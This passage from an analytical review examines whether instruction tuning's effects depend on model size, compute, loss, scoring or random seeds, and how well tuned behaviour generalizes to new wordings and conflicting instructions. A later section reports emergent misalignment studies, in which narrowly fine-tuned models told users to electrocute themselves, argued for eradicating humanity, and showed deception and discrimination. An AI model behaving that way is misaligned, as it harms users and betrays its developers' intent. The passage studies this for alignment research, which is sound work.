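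The replay test would also help distinguish overwriting from full capacity. A model with spare capacity could keep its old skills and still learn the tuning tasks, but a model at full capacity could not do both.

More than one explanation may be right. Lack of spare capacity is one possible cause of overwriting, since a model with no room left has to overwrite something to learn. Missing abilities can limit the gain whatever causes the loss. Learning the answer format and bringing out existing abilities can even be the same process, since teaching a model to answer in the right form produces a large gain if it can already do the task and little more than guessing if it cannot. These last two explanations conflict only when one implies that a particular model ignores an instruction's meaning and the other implies that it already connects the instruction with the right response.

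The most plausible explanation of the FLAN result is that tuning may have overwritten some skills at every size, but only the larger models had enough unexpressed ability to more than make up for the loss. None of these studies tested this combined explanation on FLAN's own base models.

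## Whether the threshold lies in parameters, training compute or the way performance is scored

The explanations so far attribute the FLAN result to parameter count. But FLAN's larger base models also had more training compute, so either quantity could separate the models that tuning helped from those it harmed. Thresholds like this may also come partly from how researchers score the answers.

### The compute figures in the 2022 survey

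*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects results in which large models could do something that smaller ones could not, and calls such abilities emergent. It extends the term to techniques that bring no benefit, or do harm, until the model is large enough, and includes FLAN's instruction tuning among them. It reports that instruction tuning hurt performance at 7 × 10²¹ operations of training compute or less (8 billion parameters) and improved it at 1.3 × 10²³ (68 billion).

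The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, solved for D, shows how many tokens these figures imply:

8 billion parameters: D = 7 × 10²¹ / (6 × 8 × 10⁹) ≈ 146 billion tokens

68 billion parameters: D = 1.3 × 10²³ / (6 × 68 × 10⁹) ≈ 319 billion tokens

The 68-billion-parameter model had 8.5 times the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter model but almost 19 times the training compute. Because both quantities rise together in this model family, the FLAN experiment can't show which of them mattered.

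The token counts also affect the capacity explanation. The earlier estimate of 310 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model assumed one pass over the whole pretraining collection, but 146 billion tokens is only 18 per parameter. That is close to the 20 tokens per parameter at which Marek and colleagues' small model could still learn more Spanish without getting worse in English. If the survey's compute figures are right, pretraining probably had not filled the model's capacity.

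Wei, Tay and colleagues write that the scale at which an ability first appears "is not an immutable property of the ability" and that better data or training methods may lower it. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) were near chance, although it used less training compute. They also mention T0 as a smaller model that later benefited from instruction tuning.

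### Models that separate parameters from compute

Comparing FLAN with models from other families helps because those models combine size and compute differently. One is the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, which is decoder-only, like FLAN. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports that tuning this model on 1,836 tasks raised its accuracy from 24.3% to 49.3% on MMLU and from 30.8% to 36.4% on BIG-Bench Hard, with worked examples in the prompt. Neither benchmark was in the tuning data.

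The table orders five models by estimated training compute.

| Base model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Training compute | Effect of tuning on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience's causal decoder | 4.8 billion | 168 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | Gain |
| FLAN's 8B model | 8 billion | 146 billion | 7 × 10²¹ | Loss |
| T0's 3B model | 3 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1 × 10²² | Gain |
| PaLM 8B | 8 billion | 780 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | Gain |
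| FLAN's 68B model | 68 billion | 319 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Gain |

Two of these token counts are inferred. The survey's compute figure for PaLM 62B implies 780 billion tokens, and the estimate for PaLM 8B assumes the same number. For T0, the formula's result has to be halved because T5 is an encoder-decoder. The survey's figure of 3.3 × 10²² for the 11-billion-parameter T5 then implies 1 trillion tokens. T0's base model was trained on a further 100 billion tokens of text prediction.

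These results rule out a general threshold between 8 and 68 billion parameters, since three models with 8 billion or fewer improved after tuning. They also rule out a general threshold between 7 × 10²¹ and 1.3 × 10²³ operations, because the causal decoder improved with less training compute than the FLAN model that got worse.

Some of these gains are weak evidence that tuning does no harm, because PaLM 8B started at chance on MMLU, as T0's base model did on most of its tests. The causal decoder started well above chance and also improved, but its benchmark partly resembled its training tasks. Either parameters or training compute could still determine the threshold within one model family tuned by one procedure.

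Small models trained on far more data would better test whether parameter count or compute sets the threshold. Alibaba says it pretrained its Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens. A model with 0.6 billion parameters that processed all of them would have used about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, the same as FLAN's 68-billion-parameter model, which has over a hundred times as many parameters. FLAN's tuning should improve the smaller model on held-out tasks if compute alone sets the threshold, and make it worse if parameter count alone does.

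### Pretraining loss as a common measure

Parameters and training tokens both matter because they help the model predict text. Pretraining loss directly measures how well it does so. It is the average of −ln p over tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large one trained briefly.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues pretrained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text. They tested the models on 12 English and Chinese datasets about every 43 billion tokens. At equal loss, models of different sizes scored about the same. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, largely followed the same curves of score against loss.

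On eight datasets, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese tests, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size. For a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with N parameters is approximately

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. If an ability appears when the loss falls below η, the required size is

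N* = N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/α)

Suppose that η is 2.2, α is 0.3, and better training lowers L∞ from 1.8 to 1.7 (the last three figures are invented). Then η − L∞ grows from 0.4 to 0.5, and N* falls by slightly more than half. An ability that appears at 60 billion parameters in one model family could therefore appear at about 29 billion in a better-trained one.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the ability to recall sequences from the prompt. Larger models acquired this ability after fewer training examples than smaller ones, but at about the same loss. In one test, however, the smallest model acquired it at a slightly higher loss than the others.

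It is unknown whether the same holds for instruction tuning. Du and colleagues tested only untuned models, so their curves don't show the score after tuning or how much tuning changes it. They also cite earlier work by Yi Tay and colleagues, in which models with equal pretraining loss performed differently after fine-tuning because their architectures differed.

We also cannot compare FLAN and T0 by loss, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. In addition, T5, the model T0 is built on, was trained mostly to restore deleted text, not to predict the next token. The comparison would be simple within a single model family. The 6-billion-parameter model of Du and colleagues used about 1.1 × 10²³ operations over 3 trillion tokens, and their 32-billion-parameter model reached the same total after about 560 billion. Researchers could instruction-tune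 those two checkpoints to compare sizes at equal compute, then tune two checkpoints of different sizes with equal loss.

### Total and active parameters

For some models, even the number of parameters is ambiguous. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a gating network sends each token to only one or two of them. The total number of parameters can therefore be many times the number used for any one token.

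Zhou, Du and colleagues tuned Switch mixture-of-experts models alongside ordinary T5 models that use the same number of operations per token. The table gives their percentage accuracy on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Operations per token | Total parameters | Untuned | Tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 0.3 billion | 0.25 billion | 25.7 | 35.6 | +9.9 |
| Switch-Base | 0.3 billion | 3.5 billion | 28.3 | 38.0 | +9.7 |
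| T5-Large | 1.0 billion | 0.78 billion | 25.1 | 44.7 | +19.6 |
| Switch-Large | 1.0 billion | 26 billion | 24.0 | 46.1 | +22.1 |
| T5-XL | 3.6 billion | 3 billion | 25.3 | 50.3 | +25.0 |
| T5-XXL | 13.9 billion | 11 billion | 26.1 | 52.6 | +26.5 |
| Switch-XXL | 13.9 billion | 395 billion | 24.6 | 55.6 | +31.0 |

Total parameters predict the gain poorly. Switch-Base has slightly more parameters than T5-XL but gained 9.7 points, while T5-XL gained 25.0. Its gain almost equals that of T5-Base, which does the same amount of computation per token with a fourteenth of the parameters. The extra experts raised the tuned scores by only 1.4 to 3.0 points within each matched pair. The Switch and T5 models were also pretrained on different data, which may account for part of that increase.

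Zhou, Du and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models benefit more from instruction tuning than ordinary models do. The difference in gains is much larger in their overall averages than on MMLU. At the smallest size in the table, the overall average rose by 16.6 points for Switch, a mixture-of-experts model, and by 7.7 for T5, an ordinary one. But before tuning, Switch scored 0.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, while T5 scored 27.7%. That benchmark counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, so Switch probably failed to give answers in the required form, and much of its larger gain came from starting lower. After tuning, its overall average was only 2.9 points higher than T5's.

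### Whether scoring can create a threshold

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many sudden improvements come from the metric. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others. An answer of k tokens is then entirely correct with probability

accuracy = p^k

If p, the probability of getting each token right, rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 across three model sizes (invented figures), the expected number of wrong tokens in a five-token answer falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Accuracy, which requires all five tokens to be right, goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden rise when plotted.

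"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in performance come from the choice of metric. When GPT-3 models were given arithmetic problems, such as adding two four-digit numbers, accuracy jumped at the largest size, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With more test problems, even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. The jumps the paper examined in LaMDA disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

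Wei, Tay and colleagues had already considered part of this objection. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved with size while accuracy stayed near chance. They accept that such metrics can hide progress, but say this does not explain why the jump occurs where it does. Du and colleagues scored MMLU by the probability of the correct choice and by the Brier score. On both measures, models did better than guessing only after their pre-training loss fell below about 2.2. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some sharp transitions but not all of them.

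For the FLAN result, it matters little whether the change was sharp, because the tuned and base models' scores can cross without a jump in either. It matters more whether the metric could make a gain look like a loss.

On a single question, the choice of metric cannot change whether tuning appears to help or hurt, provided that a higher probability of the right answer always earns a higher score. For example, raising a probability p from 0.5 to 0.6 also raises p⁵. When scores are averaged over several questions, however, two metrics can disagree about whether tuning helped. Suppose tuning changes the probabilities a model gives to the correct answers to two yes/no questions from 0.55 and 0.10 to 0.45 and 0.40 (invented figures). The average probability rises from 0.325 to 0.425, but accuracy falls from 50% to zero because both correct answers now have probabilities below 0.5.

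The way a grading program reads answers can also reverse a gain. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers to MATH-500, a mathematics test, with two grading programs. For Kimi-K2, a model with about 1 trillion parameters, the tuned version scored 0.4 points higher than the base model with one program and 0.4 points lower with the other. Each difference is only two problems out of 500, so the result is a tie. The choice of program made a larger difference for Qwen3-14B, whose tuned version trailed its base model by 10.8 points with one program and 0.8 with the other.

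Scoring is unlikely to explain the whole FLAN pattern, since the largest models gained about 15 points on average. But it could have turned a small loss at 8 billion parameters into a small gain, or the reverse. Wei, Bosma and colleagues published no probabilities for the small models' answers that would show whether it did.

### Variation between training runs

A size comparison with one run per size can also mislead by chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They did 200 runs at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly failed.

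The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size. A single series of runs could still show a sudden jump, because one run might fail and the next, at a larger size, succeed. Some runs also succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did, so the smallest model that can learn a skill may be much smaller than the apparent threshold.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in language models. They randomly reset part of the final layers of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, then trained each model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 runs of the smaller model formed two groups. One scored near zero because it failed to answer in multiple-choice form, and the other reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. All runs of the larger model scored around that level or higher. The split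 also appeared in the loss, so scoring by accuracy did not create it.

The FLAN comparison appears to have used one tuning run per size. Luck alone probably doesn't explain its result, because the three smallest models all got worse and the two largest both improved. If harm and gain had been equally likely at every size, that exact pattern would have had a 1 in 32 chance of occurring. But another run at 8 billion parameters might have produced a gain. FLAN's models probably varied less than the Qwen models did, since Wei, Bosma and colleagues tuned them without resetting any layers.

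### Comparisons of base and tuned models since 2025

Recent comparisons do not show a general loss from instruction tuning at 8 billion parameters or below. In *LLMzSzŁ*, Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues (2025) tested models on almost 19,000 multiple-choice questions from Polish national exams and scored them by the probability of each answer. Tuning improved eight of the nine models they compared, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Llama-3 gained 3.5 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.8 at 70 billion. The first version of Mistral-7B lost 1.8 points, while a later version of the same size gained 0.7.

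Munjal and colleagues compared 16 models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, including preference-tuned models. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. The table gives results for six models on MATH-500, in percent.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-3B | 29.0 | 67.2 | +38.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.0 | 86.2 | +14.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8 | 78.0 | −10.8 |
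| Llama3-70B | 52.6 | 59.8 | +7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8 | 95.2 | +5.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | +0.4 |

On MATH-500, the small models gained most from instruction tuning, the opposite of the FLAN pattern, and several large base models matched or beat their tuned versions. A base model that already solves 94% of the problems has little room to improve. The tuning data may also have included mathematics, in which case MATH-500 is not a held-out task.

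Other tests in the same study gave different results. On GSM8K without worked examples, the tuned Llama3-70B scored 32.7 points below its base model. On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, the tuned Llama3-3B lost 33.1 points and Kimi-K2 lost 6.1. The loss for Llama3-3B is doubtful because the model's published base scores match SmolLM-3B's in six of the seven categories, which suggests a mistake in the table.

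Munjal and colleagues also started each of the base models' attempts from a different likely first token, but sampled the tuned models' attempts at random. The first method may have produced more varied attempts, which helps when only one of 20 has to be right. The study therefore doesn't show what tuning did to a single ordinary answer.

The benefit of instruction tuning is still hard to find in the smallest models. Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025), in *CLASS-IT*, tuned decoder-only models of 100 and 140 million parameters that they had pretrained on about as much text as a ten-year-old child has encountered. Tuning on conversations and question-answer pairs brought small improvements after further training on individual tasks, but no consistent zero-shot gain. The zero-shot tests mostly measured grammar and factual knowledge rather than the ability to follow instructions. The models were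 also trained with thousands of times less compute than FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model, so either their small size or too little pretraining could explain the lack of a consistent gain.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of lecture notes for physics students, still repeats the original result that instruction tuning reduced generalization in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and gives limited capacity as a possible explanation. The notes exclude developments after spring 2025, but the passage also omits T0 and the tuned PaLM 8B, which appeared well before then.

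## Whether trained behavior carries over to new wordings, conflicting demands and new situations

The experiments so far test whether a tuned model can do a new kind of task, not whether it behaves as its developers intended in a new situation. A model may follow an instruction when it is phrased one way but not another, or do the usual task when the user has asked for something else. It may also carry habits from a narrow set of training examples into unrelated conversations.

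Most of the evidence on these questions comes from comparisons of models that developers had already tuned. It can show that larger tuned models behave differently from smaller ones, but not how much instruction tuning contributed at each size.

### Unfamiliar wordings

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace compared instructions from the models' tuning data with 319 new ones that graduate students wrote. Both sets suited the test tasks, which came from MMLU and BIG-bench. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with MMLU weighted at one quarter.

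| Model | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | −2.2 |
| T0++, 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | −2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | −5.2 |

Sun and colleagues report an average loss of over five points, but the five losses in their table average 3.8. The losses also varied widely across tasks. Both Alpaca models lost about 15 points on classification with more than two categories, while no model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU. The students' instructions for MMLU resembled the familiar ones, and the models' internal representations of the two sets were close together. The loss therefore seems to depend on how much a new wording differs from the training data.

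The researchers repeated the comparison with Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters to see whether size helped. The gap in performance between familiar and new instructions did not shrink as the models grew. The larger models may still have been more robust, because a small model that already scores near chance can't drop much further when the instructions are new.

A further test suggests that even the 11-billion-parameter model relied heavily on familiar phrasing. On seven BIG-bench datasets, it did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct instruction in new words, as long as both tasks used the same answer format. This is consistent with the earlier tests, in which misleading instructions did little harm.

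### Rewording and size in newer models

Newer models still respond differently to different wordings, but within a model family the larger ones usually vary less. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, asked three tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether passages in search results answered a query, using ten paraphrases of the same task. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant passages rank near the top.

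| Parameters | Average score | Worst paraphrase | Best paraphrase | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.375 | 0.200 | 0.475 | 0.091 |
| 4 billion | 0.638 | 0.568 | 0.691 | 0.033 |
| 8 billion | 0.710 | 0.689 | 0.727 | 0.013 |

The choice of paraphrase could more than double the smallest model's score, but it changed the largest model's score by 0.04. The standard deviation fell by a factor of about 2.7 with each step up in model size, so these three results give no sign of a particular size at which robustness appears.

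Choi then trained each model further on 10,000 examples of the task, using a single instruction in each run, and tested it again on the ten paraphrases. This reduced the standard deviation by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter model already varied little across paraphrases. One training instruction lowered its standard deviation and another raised it, and neither change was statistically reliable. Training on one wording can therefore make a small model more robust to others, at least when the task stays the same.

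The scoring method can also affect the conclusion. On a product-search task, the 8-billion-parameter model appeared more sensitive to wording after further training when it was scored on the answers it generated. The increase disappeared when Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers. Formatting errors can't explain the difference, because the model had generated a permitted answer more than 99% of the time.

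Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found the same trend with size in a much larger set of 50 open models. They estimated how much each combination of words in a question contributed to the probability of the correct answer, then measured how much these contributions changed when the prompt changed slightly, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". Within a model series, larger models were more stable. Almost all the tuned models were more stable than their base models, which is some evidence that tuning itself helps.

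Most of these tests changed only the formatting, but a test with paraphrases gave the same result. Even when a model's answer stayed the same, the processing behind it could differ, with 60% to 80% of the important contributions changing considerably or reversing direction.

Contrary to the trend, larger models in some families are more sensitive to prompt wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites results for Meta's Llama-2-chat models in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion, even though the average score improved. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) covers models that process images as well as text and score a sequence of actions against an instruction. It reports that larger models tended to be more sensitive to paraphrases in both the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families.

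Even the strongest models can fail after a small change in a request. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, using 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. They created nine variants of each prompt by rephrasing it, adding a further requirement, or changing a detail. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions for only 78.4% of them, a relative drop of 18.3%. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 58.0% and 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%.

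Those two drops exaggerate the difference in robustness. If a model passed each version independently with probability p, it would pass all ten with probability p¹⁰. That is 66% for a model with GPT-5's accuracy and 0.4% for one with Qwen3-0.6B's. A low starting accuracy therefore produces a large drop even if wording has no special effect.

The results for rephrasing alone also favor the larger model, though they have the same problem. Llama-3.3-70B passed 92.1% of the original prompts, and in 88.9% of cases it also passed three rephrased versions. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0% to 41.4%. However, size and accuracy on the original prompts do not fully predict how well a model handles rephrasing. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts but 7th when it had to pass all ten versions.

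### Instructions that conflict with the usual task

Rewording an instruction leaves the correct answer unchanged. A harder test is to give an instruction that conflicts with how a model normally does a familiar task. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told five tuned Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters to choose an incorrect option in multiple-choice questions, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to a math problem.

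A model that can't solve an item may give a wrong answer by accident, which would look like obedience. The researchers therefore counted only the items that the model had answered correctly under the usual instruction:

failure rate = (items with the correct answer under both instructions) / (items with the correct answer under the usual instruction)

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions but, when told to choose a wrong option, still gives the correct answer to 60 of those 80. Its failure rate is 75%. The table shows the actual failure rates, in percent, for six of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

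| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Multi-class Sentiment (short informal texts) | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| FinancialPhraseBank (sentiment in financial news) | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| MAWPS (math word problems) | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
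| MultiArith (math word problems) | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

On RACE-Middle, the smallest model solved 70% of the questions under the usual instruction. But when told to choose a wrong answer, it still gave the correct one on 95.72% of those questions. The largest model's failure rate was 4.15%.

The steepest fall came between 4 and 9 billion parameters on RACE-Middle, but between 2 and 4 billion on ARC-Challenge and both sentiment tests. So compliance has no single size threshold, even within one model family.

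The results between 4 and 9 billion parameters also depend heavily on the wording of the conflicting instruction. On FinancialPhraseBank, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57.3% over the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points. Given that average and spread, the model must have failed less than about 7% of the time with one wording and more than 84% of the time with another. At 27 billion parameters, the standard deviation on this dataset was only 1.3 points.

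On MultiArith, the failure rate rose from 5.19% at 9 billion parameters to 17.73% at 27 billion, although the larger model solved 97% of the problems and the smaller one 78%. This reversal is probably not a general effect of size, because the test has only 180 problems, the largest model's failure rate varied by almost 9 points between wordings, and no other dataset shows a comparable rise between these two sizes.

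The low failure rates of some small models in mathematics are weak evidence that they followed the instruction, because the metric counts any answer other than the original one as compliance. A model that tries to double the answer and miscalculates also passes. The 2-billion-parameter model solved 6% of the MultiArith problems under the usual instruction, so its failure rate of 21.5% is based on about 11 problems. On multiple-choice questions, random guessing would produce a failure rate of 25%, so only rates well below that clearly show that the model followed the instruction.

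Farajidizaji and Raina also turned off the models' reasoning mode and, except in mathematics, read the answer from the probabilities of the first token. To comply, a model had to find the correct answer and then avoid it without writing anything down. A small model might understand the instruction but be unable to do both steps at once. The researchers say their results show when models fail but don't explain why they fail.

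Jang and colleagues, cited by Sun and colleagues, found earlier that larger models did worse on prompts containing a negated instruction. The improvement in Qwen3.5 may therefore depend on how Alibaba trained these models as well as on their size.

### Preference training in 2021 and 2022

Early studies of preference training and related methods found a pattern much like FLAN's. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic tried to make language models of up to 52 billion parameters more helpful, honest and harmless. One of their main methods was a prompt containing sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant, and its benefits grew with model size. Small models lost some of their other abilities, a loss the researchers call an alignment tax, but large models did not.

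Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied preference training to models in the same size range in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The small models' scores fell on a wide range of language tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot tests and stayed about the same when the prompt contained worked examples. The larger models' results suggest that preference training mostly made existing abilities easier to use, since worked examples could do the same for a model without that training.

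Also in 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training could greatly improve a small model's answers to the kinds of requests it was trained on. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, they report that people preferred answers from their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The test prompts came from users of OpenAI's models, as did much of the training data, and GPT-3 had not been trained to follow such requests. The result therefore does not mean that the small model knew more or could solve harder problems.

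The evidence that InstructGPT's behavior carried over to unfamiliar situations is weaker. The 175-billion-parameter version could answer questions about computer code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were rare in its tuning data. But it sometimes replied in English to requests in another language. The researchers demonstrated these abilities with selected examples and did not compare them across model sizes. Later work on BLOOMZ and mT0 gave firmer evidence that tuning on English tasks can carry over to other languages.

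Later results do not support a general rule that preference training reduces the abilities of small models but not large ones. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored worse on several public language tests after preference training, though mixing ordinary pretraining text into that training reduced the loss. In the comparison by Munjal and colleagues, which included preference-tuned models, some small models improved and some large ones got worse, depending on the test.

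### Narrow training that spreads unwanted behavior

Unwanted behavior can carry over too. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this when they trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model's responses included telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. It occurred in about 20% of answers to eight questions they had selected for interesting results, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

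In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in a model with 0.5 billion parameters by training it on narrow sets of bad advice. If this effect requires a minimum model size, that minimum must be lower than 0.5 billion parameters.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, nevertheless found what looks like a threshold with insecure code. They trained two versions of each of 12 open models, which ranged from 4 to 671 billion parameters, one on insecure code and the other on secure code. Each version completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about how the speaker would respond to a betrayal, and another model rated the completions from 0 to 10. They measured the effect as the difference in rating between the two versions, which excludes harm that any training on code would cause.

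The table shows the models with a significant effect in at least one of two training runs. Larger numbers mean that insecure code made the model worse, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Model | Total parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
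| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only two open models had a significant effect in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between model size and effect was 0.67 when GPT-4o was included, with its size estimated at 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that emergent misalignment may require a minimum capacity.

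The case for a threshold at 200 billion parameters is weak, however. Llama-3.1-70B had a larger average effect than Qwen3-235B, and its effect counts as inconsistent only because its first result, 0.99, was not statistically significant, while Qwen3-235B's nearly identical 1.02 was. The parameter count is also debatable, because both models with a consistent effect are mixture-of-experts models and the researchers counted all their parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion, so by that measure both are smaller than Llama-3.1-70B.

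When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, every one became significantly worse on the same sentence openings. The effect still grew with model size (correlation 0.90), but it had no minimum size within the tested range. Some of this carryover is unsurprising, because bad medical advice and several of the test categories both concern harm to people. On TruthfulQA, a more distant test made up of questions that invite common falsehoods, 7 of the 12 models became less truthful.

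Schreiber and Goldstein also cite experiments by Chua and colleagues in which the training data made a similar difference at a single model size. In Qwen3-32B, medical data produced misaligned answers about 42% of the time, while insecure code produced none. In the 8-billion-parameter version, medical data produced misaligned answers 0% to 9% of the time.

The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models repeatedly during 40 steps of training on insecure code. At step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of what it would learn about writing such code but showed no significant misalignment. Across all the affected runs, the models had on average learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. If the researchers had stopped every run at step 8, they would have found no effect at any size. Longer training might also have produced an effect in some of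 the smaller models. They also found that cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and hardly affected the model's skill at the task.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and abusive language. To avoid counting the trained behavior itself, they excluded test questions from the same subject area as the training data. Their score is the increase in bad behavior as a share of the largest possible increase:

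shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.5. The table averages the shifts over behaviors and datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
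| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

Comparisons within a model family are the most informative because those models have the most in common. The two Gemma-3 models were nearly tied, and the larger Qwen3 model changed slightly less than the smaller one. The two extreme results may have causes specific to those models. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the training method changed the attention layers in only a quarter of the model. The researchers also ran each combination of model and dataset only once and used the same learning rate for every model, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

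These results do not rule out a stronger effect in models above 200 billion parameters, since the largest model tested had 70 billion. They agree with Schreiber and Goldstein on the eight questions from the original study, where models trained on insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers. But the same models showed more discrimination on the broader test, with an average shift of 0.18. Anyone using only the original questions would have concluded that these models were too small to be affected.

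## What the thresholds do and do not imply for alignment

Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. FLAN's size threshold suggests a hopeful inference about it. If large models carry instruction following over to new kinds of task better than small ones do, perhaps they will also carry good conduct over to new situations. The inference has three premises and a conclusion:

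1. Training covers only a sample of the situations a model will meet.
2. Larger models are better at learning the general rule behind the sample.
3. Models learn values from training in the same way as they learn tasks.
4. Alignment training therefore generalizes better as models grow.

### Who holds a similar view

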